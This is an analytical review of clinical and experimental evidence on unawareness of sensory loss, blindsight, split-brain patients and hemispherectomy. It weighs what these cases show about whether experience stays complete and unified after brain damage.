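Dennett concludes that the brain can assume "more of the same" without filling in the missing details. He compares this with a painting of Dresden in which he saw tiny people in various costumes crossing a bridge. Close up, they were only blobs of paint, and he doubts that his brain had ever represented their hands or hats. He accepts that only experiments can settle the question. If he is right, a scene can seem complete even if the brain hasn't represented all of it, as long as the brain doesn't register a gap.

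Peli and colleagues suggest that after many injuries the brain closes up the area around the missing part of the visual field and adds nothing to fill it. This "carving" is like folding a map so that one town disappears and its neighbours touch. Two patients with small gaps near the centre of their sight saw one of a person's shoulders as thinner than the other, and a line that ran through the gap looked too short. The hypothesis explains these distortions well, but it still needs clinical tests.

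People often don't notice gaps in their sight, so the pixel analogy is misleading here, because deleted pixels leave visible specks. Pictures meant to show what eye disease looks like usually have black patches. Peli and colleagues cite a study in which all 50 patients with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, rejected such pictures, and 26% reported no visible loss. In another study, most people with gaps in their central sight were completely unaware of them, although 44% said that objects sometimes disappeared.

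### Losing sight without knowing it

*Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss* compares three studies of patients with visual-field loss. In one, 62% of patients with hemianopia, the loss of half of the visual field, were unaware of it, and in another 19% were. In the third, 16% of 479 patients did not complain of their visual-field loss, though some may have known about it without mentioning it. According to *A Prospective Profile of Visual Field Loss following Stroke*, 51 of those 479 patients had no visual symptoms.

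The researchers who found the 62% figure thought most of these patients had simply not discovered their loss. This is plausible, because people can bring whatever they want to see into the half that still works. *Visual Field Test With Gaze Check Tasks* describes a patient who was unaware of his hemianopia and could read the smallest letters on both sides in a test that did not check where he was looking. Patients may also underestimate how far the damage extends. *Sightblind* (Bola, Gall and Sabel, 2013) reviews evidence that even the "intact" half is slower and less sensitive to contrast than normal.

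Some patients deny a loss even when the evidence is plain. In Anton's syndrome, damage to the visual cortex on both sides makes people blind, but they insist that they can see. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects, denied any loss of sight and gave made-up accounts of her surroundings. Most of the evidence comes from single cases like hers, so there is no good estimate of how common the syndrome is.

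Its cause is also uncertain. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* mentions memory loss, confusion and damage to a part of the brain that monitors vision. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* favours damage to the fibres that connect brain regions. The cause matters because it bears on what the woman experienced. If the monitoring system fails to detect that visual signals have stopped, she may have had no visual experience and been wrong to think she did. But if she mistook vivid mental images for sight, she had an experience and was wrong only about its source.

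### Denial of paralysis, and neglect

In 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the term anosognosia for patients who seemed unaware that one side of their body was paralysed. Some claim to have clapped when only one hand moved. In *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025) report that estimates of its frequency after damage to the right hemisphere range from 13% to 58%. The range is about 10% to 32% if researchers don't count patients who fail to mention the paralysis but acknowledge it when asked. Estimates after damage to the left hemisphere range from 3.6% to 50%, but the highest comes from a study of just eight patients, four of whom denied their paralysis.

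The choice of test explains some of this variation. Damage to the left side of the brain often impairs language, so many patients can't take part in an interview. In one group of 42 patients with left-sided damage, researchers could interview only 20, and found anosognosia in 2 of them (10%). Using a test with drawings and a visual rating scale, they could assess 30 patients, and found anosognosia in 12 (40%).

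The Wada test also briefly paralyses the side of the body opposite the anaesthetised hemisphere. In an early study of eight patients, all remembered the weakness after the left hemisphere was anaesthetised, but none did after the right was. Later studies mostly found smaller differences. For example, 80% of patients were unaware of the weakness after right-sided injections and 59% after left-sided ones. Patients questioned only afterwards may have noticed the weakness and then forgotten it.

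People who deny their paralysis may still have some knowledge of it. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* notes that some patients show this knowledge in their actions. For example, a patient might say that both arms work but reach for the middle of a tray, where one hand can balance it. Simioni and colleagues also describe a patient, G.B., whose denial disappeared for two days after doctors stimulated the balance system. Information about the paralysis was probably already available in G.B.'s brain but had not affected the patient's answers.

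Neglect is a related disorder in which people ignore one side of space, usually the left, and may leave the food on half of a plate. *Visuospatial Neglect* explains that hemianopia affects only vision and stops sharply at the midline, whereas neglect increases gradually towards one side. People with hemianopia also keep their sense of both sides of space. In 1978, Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked two patients with neglect to imagine standing in the cathedral square in Milan and describe it. They left out most of the buildings on their left. When they imagined standing at the opposite end, they named many of those buildings and left out the ones they had named before. So they still knew the whole square, but didn't notice that they had left half of it out of each description.

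There is less evidence about how often people are unaware of neglect. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* found 15 large studies of unawareness of paralysis but only 7 of unawareness of neglect. An examiner can see at once that an arm is paralysed, but finding out what someone is ignoring takes more work.

### Patient R

*Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) describes tests of R, a man who lost about 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and much of his medial prefrontal cortex to a brain infection in 1980. Some theories treat these regions as essential to self-awareness. R also had severe amnesia, but his intelligence was normal and most people who met him noticed nothing wrong.

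An experimenter secretly wiped black eye shadow on R's nose. When R looked in a mirror 15 minutes later, he noticed it and wiped it off. He also identified himself in all 16 photographs that included him and in none of the 16 that didn't, and did so again the next day. But when the photographs showed only faces, he recognised himself in just half. Like other people, he felt tickling more when someone else did it. In a computer task, he was as good as healthy people at judging how much control he had over a moving box.

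These results are good evidence that someone can recognise and describe himself without most of those regions, at least three decades after losing them. They do not show that R's experience of himself stayed the same, because the tests compared him with healthy people and not with R before 1980. One of his good scores may even reflect a loss. R rated his own personality slightly more consistently over a year than healthy people did, but he described himself as introverted, while his mother and sister thought he was outgoing. Philippi and colleagues suggest that his amnesia kept him from updating the picture he had of himself before the illness.

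R had also lost his sense of smell, but insisted that it worked. Blindfolded, he could not tell a lemon or an onion from odourless objects. When the blindfold came off and he saw the lemon, he said he could smell it and explained, "I guess sight makes things easier." Philippi and colleagues point out that people with a bad cold still have the brain areas that process smells, so they can notice that nothing is reaching them. R had probably lost those areas too, which would explain why he did not notice the loss. Seeing the lemon may have reminded him of its smell, so he could have had some experience of the smell but been wrong about its source.

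### Blindsight

Blindsight is the reverse case, in which some visual ability survives but the patient denies seeing. The best-studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at age eight. Phillips reports in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that GY could in some conditions tell the direction of movement on his blind side almost perfectly.

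Phillips thinks GY sees very poorly on that side and that GY is cautious about calling it seeing. His argument uses signal detection theory, in which a person says "yes" only when the response in their visual system is above some threshold. Suppose these responses vary with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 without a light and 1.5 with one. Someone who says "yes" only above 3.5 will report 2% of the lights. But if the light appears in one of two intervals and the same person has to say which, they can pick the one with the stronger response and be right 86% of the time. The same weak signal produces both results, so good guesses by someone who denies seeing don't prove that the vision is unconscious.

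Brogaard and Gatzia, in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, reply that forced choices between two options remove this kind of bias. But Phillips accepts that the guesses show a real ability. The dispute is over whether "no" means there was no experience, which forced choices don't settle.

A stronger argument comes from comparing the two tasks. The distance of 1.5 between the averages is called the sensitivity, d′. In theory, d′ should be √2 times as high when people choose between two intervals as when they answer yes or no, wherever the threshold is. *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (2025) treats the breakdown of this rule as a signature of blindsight, because patients do much worse at yes-or-no answers than the rule predicts. A high threshold can't explain this, but a threshold that changes from trial to trial can. If it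 varies as much as the responses do, the measured yes-or-no sensitivity falls from 1.5 to about 1.06.

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau suggest that GY's threshold would be unstable for still objects on his blind side, but not for moving ones, because he has no conscious experience of the still objects that could steady it. They describe an experiment that used weaker stimuli on GY's good side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and only 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers on the blind side, so he was not more cautious about everything there, but he was worse at betting in a way that distinguished his right answers from his wrong ones.

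Tests for blindsight often give different results when patients can answer with more than yes or no. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, first found the usual signs of blindsight in patient GR, but a further experiment suggested that GR had degraded conscious vision. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* notes that blindsight seems to disappear in studies that use scales with several levels of clarity. But a vague awareness that something is there may not explain how a patient knows what it is. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* describes research in which 4 of 17 patients could sense that a target was present but not identify it.

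Phillips is probably right that many patients have more visual experience than they report. But the difference between 43% and 3% is hard to explain by caution alone, and it shows that reported awareness can differ even when accuracy is equal.

### Whether a rational person could be badly wrong

Chalmers's argument against fading qualia relies on the idea that a rational, attentive person could not be badly wrong about their own experience. Critics offer anosognosia as a counterexample, but defenders reply that people with anosognosia can't reason normally. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* provides some support for this reply, linking poor awareness of deficits to damage in prefrontal areas that people also use for working memory and noticing errors. R is a difficult case for the defenders because his intelligence was normal, although he had severe amnesia and extensive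 frontal damage.

Defenders can also reply that most of these patients are not clearly wrong about their experience. A patient who denies being paralysed is wrong about an arm rather than an experience, and someone with glaucoma may be right that nothing looks black. The woman with Anton's syndrome and R's claims about smell come closer to real counterexamples, but both could involve mental images. In each case, an examiner could also find something the patient was unable to do, whereas Chalmers's Joe can do everything he could before.

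Anosognosia therefore only slightly weakens Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips. It matters more for claims about injured people, because an injury can damage the abilities people use to judge their own experience. Someone who thinks that experience survives the loss of neurons can't assume that the patient would have noticed losing it.

Experience might even shrink without affecting anything a person would normally report. Bayne discusses experiments by the psychologist George Sperling, who briefly showed people 12 letters and numbers in three rows of four. They could report only about four characters. But when a tone just after the display vanished indicated which row to report, they could name about three of the four in that row. Since they didn't know the row in advance, they must have had information about roughly nine of the 12. Bayne thinks the most natural explanation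 is that they experienced more than they could report, though others disagree. If he is right, an injury could remove some of that extra experience without changing how the person describes an ordinary scene.

Dennett would reject the idea of a loss of experience that made no difference to anything the brain did. He thinks the brain makes many small judgements that affect one another and guide behaviour, with no inner viewer to appreciate the result. On his view, once we know that R cannot detect smells but believes and says that he can, there is no further fact about whether he has an experience of smell. This removes the need to look for hidden experiences, but it also means that saying R's experience is still whole adds nothing to a full account of what he can do, believe and say.

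### Measures that don't rely on the patient's verdict

Researchers can sometimes learn about a loss without asking patients whether anything is missing. In *Illusory Stimuli Can Be Used to Identify Retinal Blind Spots*, Crossland, Dakin and Bex (2007) used an illusion like Ramachandran's twinkling patch to map gaps in the sight of eight people with retinal disease. Six saw the illusion, including three of the four who did not notice their gaps. The edges of the illusion matched the damaged area well. The method depends on patients describing the illusion accurately. It also maps where signals from the eye are missing, and experience may not be missing in the same places.

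Reaction times can reveal visual processing that a patient doesn't acknowledge. Carota, Bianchini and colleagues (2013), in *The “Altitudinal Anton’s Syndrome”*, tested a man who had lost the upper half of his sight and denied having any visual problem. He did not respond deliberately to things in the blind area, but they made him react faster when the same things appeared in the lower half, so his brain was still processing them. This doesn't show that he experienced them, because unconscious processing could probably have had the same effect.

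Researchers who use bets and confidence ratings to test for awareness assume that people who consciously see something can usually tell their good answers from their bad ones. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, researchers reduced activity in the first layer of a trained artificial network to 1% of its normal strength. The network could still tell images apart well, but its confidence no longer predicted whether it was right. A similar mismatch in a patient might therefore come from a weak signal, so it does not by itself show that the patient has lost an experience that an otherwise identical signal would normally produce.

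Measurements of the eyes may be more useful for patients who cannot speak. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* reports a study of eight people with blindness caused by brain damage. Four often reported some awareness on the blind side, and the other four rarely did. Researchers have to learn from people whose reports they trust which eye responses go with awareness, and then assume that the same link holds in a damaged brain.

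Studying patients before and after planned brain surgery could reduce this problem. Researchers could identify which responses accompany a patient's reports before the operation, then look for the same responses afterwards. They would still have to assume that the operation had not changed the link between those responses and experience.

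## Whether a divided or halved brain keeps one unified experience

Doctors sometimes divide a brain or take half of it out of use, nearly always because the patient has severe epilepsy that drugs don't control.

| Procedure | What doctors do | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Callosotomy | Cut all or part of the corpus callosum | Both hemispheres, each still connected to the deep structures and the body |
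| Hemispherectomy | Remove one hemisphere | The other hemisphere and the deep structures |
| Hemispherotomy | Cut one hemisphere's connections but leave it in the skull with its blood supply | One working hemisphere and one that is alive but isolated |
| Wada test | Put much of one hemisphere to sleep for a few minutes | The whole brain, once the drug wears off |

Callosotomy can stop a seizure on one side of the brain from spreading to the other. Some surgeons also cut the smaller bundles that join the hemispheres. People call the patients "split-brain" after either operation.

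### Testing each hemisphere separately

In 1860 the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted that cutting the corpus callosum would turn one soul into two, as cutting a worm makes two worms. William McDougall was so sure that it would not that he offered his own brain for the operation if he ever became incurably ill. Schechter (2018) recounts both stories in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, along with what happened after the surgeon van Wagenen began performing it on epileptic patients around 1940. The neurologist Andrew Akelaitis examined the patients at length and found very little wrong. By 1949 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch could joke that the corpus callosum's only demonstrable function was to spread seizures.

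Van Wagenen probably didn't cut all the way through the corpus callosum, but the tests were also flawed because they let the hemispheres work together. Cats and monkeys seemed normal after a callosotomy too, until Ronald Myers and Roger Sperry also cut the optic chiasm, where nerves from the two eyes cross. Each eye then sent signals only to the hemisphere on its own side. An animal could learn to choose O over X with one eye open and X over O with the other, without the two lessons interfering.

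Human patients keep the optic chiasm, so covering one eye doesn't isolate a hemisphere. But anything a person sees to the left of where they are looking reaches the right hemisphere first, and anything to the right reaches the left hemisphere first. An experimenter can therefore show a picture to one hemisphere by flashing it on one side, too briefly for the eyes to move. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand, so the experimenter can also choose which hemisphere answers.

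Schechter describes an experiment that Sperry published in 1968. A dollar sign appears on the left and a question mark on the right. The patient says he saw only a question mark, but when he closes his eyes and uses his left hand to draw what he saw, he draws a dollar sign. Asked what he has drawn, he says a question mark. He corrects himself when he opens his eyes, but may not know why he drew a dollar sign.

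Information about the dollar sign clearly reached the patient's hand but not his speech, but that doesn't settle whether a second subject saw it. In a related experiment, retold by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) in *Split-Brain*, researchers flashed a digit to the right hemisphere of a patient called Joe. Joe guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower, until he said the right number. De Haan and colleagues point out that, although this looks like a game between two players, Joe may have known the number throughout and had trouble saying it, with the pointing helping him find the word.

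### What the two sides still share

In the first weeks or months after surgery, some patients find one hand unbuttoning a shirt while the other tries to button it. Later, most say they feel much as they did before, and their families agree. These reports are weaker evidence for a single subject than they seem, because both hemispheres share a body and receive information about the same conversations and the movements of both hands. Akelaitis's examinations also show that ordinary tests can miss many effects of the surgery.

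Laboratory tests give better evidence that the two hemispheres still share something. According to de Haan and colleagues, split-brain patients can report, in speech or with either hand, whether something appeared anywhere in view and where it was. Most can't tell whether two pictures on opposite sides match, but they can tell whether two sloping lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and whether a dot seems to jump from one side to the other.

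Which half of an image patients respond to can also depend more on the task than on the hand they use. Jerre Levy, Colwyn Trevarthen and Sperry showed patients faces made of the left half of one person's face and the right half of another's. Patients mostly matched the left half when they picked out a matching face, whichever hand they used, but mostly named the right half when they named the face.

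Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, found similar results in two patients whose scans showed a complete cut. The patients couldn't compare things across the midline, but they always knew when something had appeared. They also reported its location, orientation and identity much better than chance, wherever it was and whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. This was also true of answers they felt confident about, so unconscious guessing seemed unlikely. The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception but doesn't create two conscious perceivers. Pinto, de Haan and Lamme (2017), in *The Split-Brain Phenomenon Revisited*, call this model "conscious unity, split perception".

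### Other explanations for unified responses

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, argue that two separate streams of consciousness could produce the same answers. Either hemisphere can guide either hand in simple pointing tasks, so the hemisphere that saw the target may also have moved the hand on its own side of the body. Rough information about location could cross through the midbrain, which the surgery spares. The hemispheres might also inform each other through small movements of the eyes or face, a process called cross-cueing. Both of Pinto's patients had decades to learn such strategies. Discover reports that Pinto and colleagues acknowledged that their patients might have found ways to reconnect the two sides.

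Patient LB shows how well cross-cueing can work. He could name any digit from 2 to 9 that experimenters flashed to his right hemisphere, but he took longer as the digits got larger. LB explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". If the digit had reached his speaking hemisphere directly, he would have had no obvious reason to take longer to name a nine than a two.

The hemispheres can also seem integrated when one of them controls both hands. When experimenters showed "hot" to one of patient JW's hemispheres and "dog" to the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. He never combined the words to draw a hot dog. His right hemisphere apparently drew the fire, and his left hemisphere then used the same hand to draw the dog.

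Pinto and colleagues replied that their patients pointed to targets about as fast with either hand. This is evidence against slow cross-cueing, but one hemisphere could still have controlled both hands. Control of both hands can't explain the correct spoken answers. Volz and colleagues note that the study gave no reaction times for those answers, so cross-cueing remains possible there, though nobody has shown that it happened.

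Confidence can also be an unreliable sign of awareness. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that a split-brain patient, DDC, was very poor at matching two things across the midline but felt very confident about his answers. He could combine the two sides when the task forced him to do it in deliberate steps. The paper proposes that he had lost a fast, automatic route between the two halves of his sight and kept a slow, conscious one. His case doesn't show that Pinto's patients were wrong about single objects, but it shows that a split-brain patient can feel sure of a wrong answer.

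Volz and colleagues also offer direct evidence for two streams. Split-brain patients could remember two sequences of patterns at once, one on each side, while people with intact brains could not. The patients also found a target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides, and the comparison group showed no such benefit. These results show two processes running at the same time, but de Haan and colleagues point out that many unconscious processes run in parallel in a healthy brain too. Volz and colleagues find it hard to believe that the right hemisphere could match pictures with words and related objects unconsciously. Their view is plausible, but blindsight is a reason not to treat it as obvious.

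### A centimetre of corpus callosum

Surgeons sometimes leave part of the corpus callosum in place. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared three patients who had a complete cut with a man, BT, who kept about one centimetre of the splenium, the back part of the corpus callosum. The splenium mainly carries visual information, so the researchers expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt by touch.

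In the hardest tests for a divided brain, one hemisphere receives the information and the other has to answer. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Test | BT, with a remnant | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Use one hand to show the place of a touch on the other | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
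| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

All four patients did well when a single hemisphere could do the whole task. TJ located all 26 touches correctly when she answered with the hand that the experimenter had touched. But when she held an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing there. BT passed every test, including those for touch. His treatment still worked despite the remnant, and his seizures that caused falls became 98% less frequent.

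Bekir and colleagues take the other three patients' failures as evidence against Pinto's claim of unified control. That seems right for TJ. NR's case is less clear, because he named three of the five objects in his left hand. The researchers count this as chance performance, assuming that a guess would be right one time in five. If NR didn't know the list of objects in advance, a guess would succeed far less often, and three correct answers would suggest that some information crossed between the hemispheres.

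Scans support the difference between BT and the others. Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, examined patients from the same new group. Bekir and colleagues report that activity in BT's two hemispheres was coordinated much as in healthy people. A Cognitive Neuroscience Society conference abstract on five patients reports that a complete cut sharply reduced this coordination.

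However, coordinated activity doesn't always mean that brain regions are communicating, because a shared input can also coordinate them. According to a later Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract on a study of eight patients, some networks for sensation and movement stayed coordinated after a complete cut, even though behaviour showed a disconnection.

Nobody knows whether BT's hemispheres were ever disconnected, because researchers first tested him nearly six years after surgery. Some earlier patients who kept only the splenium had selective problems when tested within six months. BT's brain may have reorganised around the remaining fibres. He may also have kept more fibres than some of the earlier patients, which would matter if integration breaks down only below a certain threshold.

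BT's tests also required very little information to cross. Choosing among five possible finger counts takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If BT kept a tenth of his 200 million fibres, and each carried only one bit a second, the remnant could carry 20 million bits a second. So BT could have passed even if much less crossed than before his operation. The tests show that a small remnant can be enough for one hemisphere to use what the other perceives. This is a more modest conclusion than the claim in the University of California's announcement, *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), that minimal connections can "unify consciousness".

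### How many subjects a split brain has

On the simplest reading of the classic experiments, each hemisphere has its own subject of experience after a complete cut, so one saw the dollar sign and the other saw the question mark. IIT also predicts two subjects, because each hemisphere becomes more integrated than the pair. Defenders of this reading can explain unified behaviour by the shared body and the remaining pathways. They still have to decide whether surgery created the second subject or, as Blackmon argues, revealed one that was already there.

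A second reading is that the patient's consciousness is only partly unified. De Haan and colleagues cite research in which a painful stimulus to one hand activated areas in both hemispheres even after callosotomy. Perhaps the patient experiences a single pain together with the sight of each symbol, but does not experience the two sights together. The scans can't show whether this happens, because two subjects who each felt a similar pain would also produce activity in both hemispheres.

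In 2008 Tim Bayne proposed that the patient has a single stream of consciousness that switches between the hemispheres. On this view, the stream is in the left hemisphere while the patient talks about the question mark, and it moves to the right hemisphere when the left hand starts to draw. The proposal fits the results with composite faces, where patients usually responded to one half as though it were a whole face. It also fits a study in which a brain signal that may accompany conscious detection was smaller when targets appeared on both sides at once, as if the hemispheres were competing.

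But if patients can consciously remember patterns on both sides at the same time, the stream of consciousness can't be in only one hemisphere. Bayne could answer that one of the two memories was unconscious until the stream reached it. To test that, researchers would need an independent way to tell which hemisphere was conscious at each moment, and they don't have one.

Schechter argues that a split-brain patient has two minds, each with its own perspective and able to act on its own intentions, but is still one person. Neither hemisphere recognises the other as someone else, and neither can think of itself as "the one on the right". Each identifies itself with the whole human being, and the patient's friends identify the patient the same way. Her account explains better than most why patients feel and act like one person.

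De Haan and colleagues explain that under recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to signals that loop back within the brain's sensory areas, one mind can experience things that it can't combine or report together. Someone tracking several moving dots sees them all, though each hemisphere follows those on its own side. A split-brain patient might similarly see a symbol on each side and have trouble combining them. But people with intact brains can usually say what is on both sides, so the dot example doesn't show that the patient sees both symbols.

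De Haan and colleagues, who come from several sides of this dispute, agree that the evidence can't yet settle it. They suggest asking a patient to choose one of four options by imagining the activity assigned to it, and using a scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere. Two independent choosers would agree by chance about a quarter of the time, and the chance of agreeing in all of 20 trials is (1/4)²⁰, or about one in a trillion. Consistent disagreement would be strong evidence for two agents, but consistent agreement would be harder to interpret because a signal through the deep structures could bias both choices. Surgeons now rarely perform the full operation, so there may not be many more patients to test.

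### Living with one hemisphere

Hemispherectomy destroys far more of the brain than callosotomy, but raises less doubt about whether the patient has a single experience. Some people who have lost nearly a whole hemisphere carry on fairly well, which suggests that one hemisphere, with the deep structures, is enough for a mind. In 1844 the physician Arthur Wigan went further and concluded from such cases that everyone has two minds, but the cases leave open how many minds there are when both hemispheres are present.

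The Wada test, in which a drug anesthetizes one hemisphere, gives some support to this explanation. Patients who lost a hemisphere in childhood had years to adapt, but the drug takes effect within seconds, and many patients who take the test stay awake and responsive. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, count the test among several lines of evidence that one hemisphere can support consciousness.

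Doctors often expect children to do better if they have a hemispherotomy early, since younger brains can reorganise more. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) gives IQ scores for 22 people who had the operation. The paper doesn't analyse the scores by age, but grouping them that way shows no simple advantage for the youngest.

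| Age at surgery | Patients | Average IQ | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 6 | 73 | 55 and 83 |
| 10 to 15 | 8 | 79 | 61 and 102 |
| 16 or over | 8 | 67 | 47 and 82 |

These groups are small and differ in more than age. Some of the youngest had brains that formed abnormally before birth, while others were injured around birth, and their brains may have reorganised long before surgery. In 2004 Margaret Pulsifer and her colleagues reported on 71 children who had a hemispherectomy. The children's scores differed greatly depending on the cause of their epilepsy, and usually changed little from before surgery to after. Much of the damage behind a low score may therefore have happened before the operation.

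Across Bauer's 22 patients, the volume of damaged tissue had almost no correlation with IQ (about −0.04). The patient with the highest IQ, 102, had the second-largest area of damage. All 22 were relying on one hemisphere, so how well that hemisphere worked probably mattered more than how much of the other had already been destroyed.

In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and her colleagues scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere as children and were doing unusually well. The brain's standard networks are groups of regions whose activity rises and falls together. Regions within each network were connected about as strongly as in healthy people, but connections between networks were stronger than usual. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, found the same kind of increase in a man who lost the use of a hemisphere after a stroke in adulthood. Neither study shows that the stronger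 connections caused the good recovery, since the researchers chose people who had recovered well.

Even patients who do well lose a great deal. They are blind in half of their visual field (hemianopia), and many can hardly use the fingers of the hand opposite the missing hemisphere. In 1966 Aaron Smith described a 47-year-old man who had lost his left hemisphere because of a tumour. He could swear and sing familiar songs, but could say very little in sentences of his own. Such a person may still have a single unified experience, though its contents have changed. Losing half of the visual field, for example, reduces what a patient sees but does not divide their experience.

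### Islands of awareness

After a hemispherotomy, the disconnected hemisphere can't hear, see or move anything. In some patients, smells may still reach it. In 2020 Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether such tissue could be an "island of awareness", with its own experiences, perhaps like dreams, that nobody outside could detect. The patient can't report them, because the hemisphere that controls speech has no access to the other.

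Early scans left open the possibility that an isolated hemisphere is conscious. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, found organised networks in the isolated hemispheres of two children. A computer program classed the activity as similar to that of patients with minimal signs of consciousness. Bauer and colleagues later examined eight isolated hemispheres that were intact enough to analyse, looking for the default-mode network, which is active when people daydream or remember. The network's regions were still active together in the usual pattern, but activity in regions outside it no longer moved as clearly in the opposite direction.

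Bauer and colleagues think this network is necessary for consciousness, but accept that its presence doesn't prove consciousness. Colombo and colleagues point out that such networks can persist in coma, anaesthesia and deep sleep, so an isolated hemisphere could keep its regular pattern of activity without any experience.

Colombo's team analyzed scalp EEG recordings taken from ten awake children before and after surgery. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. Afterward, the isolated cortex produced prominent slow waves, below two cycles a second, like those that normally appear in deep sleep. The waves were still present in recordings made 7 to 35 months after the operations.

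The researchers also measured how quickly the strength of the signal falls at higher frequencies. It roughly follows

power ∝ *f* ^β

where *f* is the frequency and β, the spectral exponent, is a negative number. If β is −2, the signal has a hundredth of the power at 10 cycles a second that it has at 1. If β is −3, it has a thousandth. More negative values usually go with deep sleep or anaesthesia. In nine of the ten children, the value for the isolated cortex fell outside the range of awake children in a comparison group of 44, and on average it lay between those for two stages of deeper sleep. The opposite hemisphere still looked awake.

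Both hemispheres had lost their connections with each other, but only the isolated one had also lost its connections with the thalamus and brainstem. That additional loss is probably the main cause of its slow waves.

This makes rich, continuous experience in the isolated hemisphere less likely, but doesn't rule it out. In three studies, people woken from non-REM sleep reported no experience on 50%, 22% and 28% of awakenings. On the other awakenings, they reported dreams or a sense of having dreamt something they couldn't describe. The isolated cortex also had smaller, longer waves than sleeping cortex and lacked spindles, the short bursts of activity that the thalamus normally helps to produce.

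The recordings are also limited because each child contributed only a few minutes of usable signal, and scalp electrodes can miss small areas that behave differently. Activity in the diseased hemisphere was already slightly slow before surgery. Colombo and colleagues suggest stimulating the isolated cortex with a magnetic pulse and measuring how complex its response is, a method that can detect consciousness even when slow waves are strong. Until someone does that, the slow waves are the best available reason to hope that the disconnected hemisphere feels little or nothing.

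### Parts and connections

The number of neurons left doesn't determine whether experience stays unified. Hemispherectomy removes about half the neurons in the cortex, while callosotomy leaves almost all of them in place but cuts the main connection between the hemispheres. Yet it is after callosotomy that a patient can draw a dollar sign and deny having seen one. The pixel analogy can't account for this, because pixels have no connections to cut.

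Counting connections would not be much better than counting neurons, because what the connections join seems to matter more than how many there are. BT lost most of the fibres between his hemispheres but passed every test. A hemisphere disconnected by hemispherotomy keeps a vast number of internal connections, but its activity looks like deep sleep. Connections with the deep structures help keep the cortex awake, and connections between the hemispheres let what one side perceives affect what the other side does.

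Researchers disagree about whether cutting the links between the hemispheres changes how many subjects there are. Schechter argues that it can leave two minds where there seemed to be one, while Pinto and colleagues argue that it divides perception but leaves one conscious subject.
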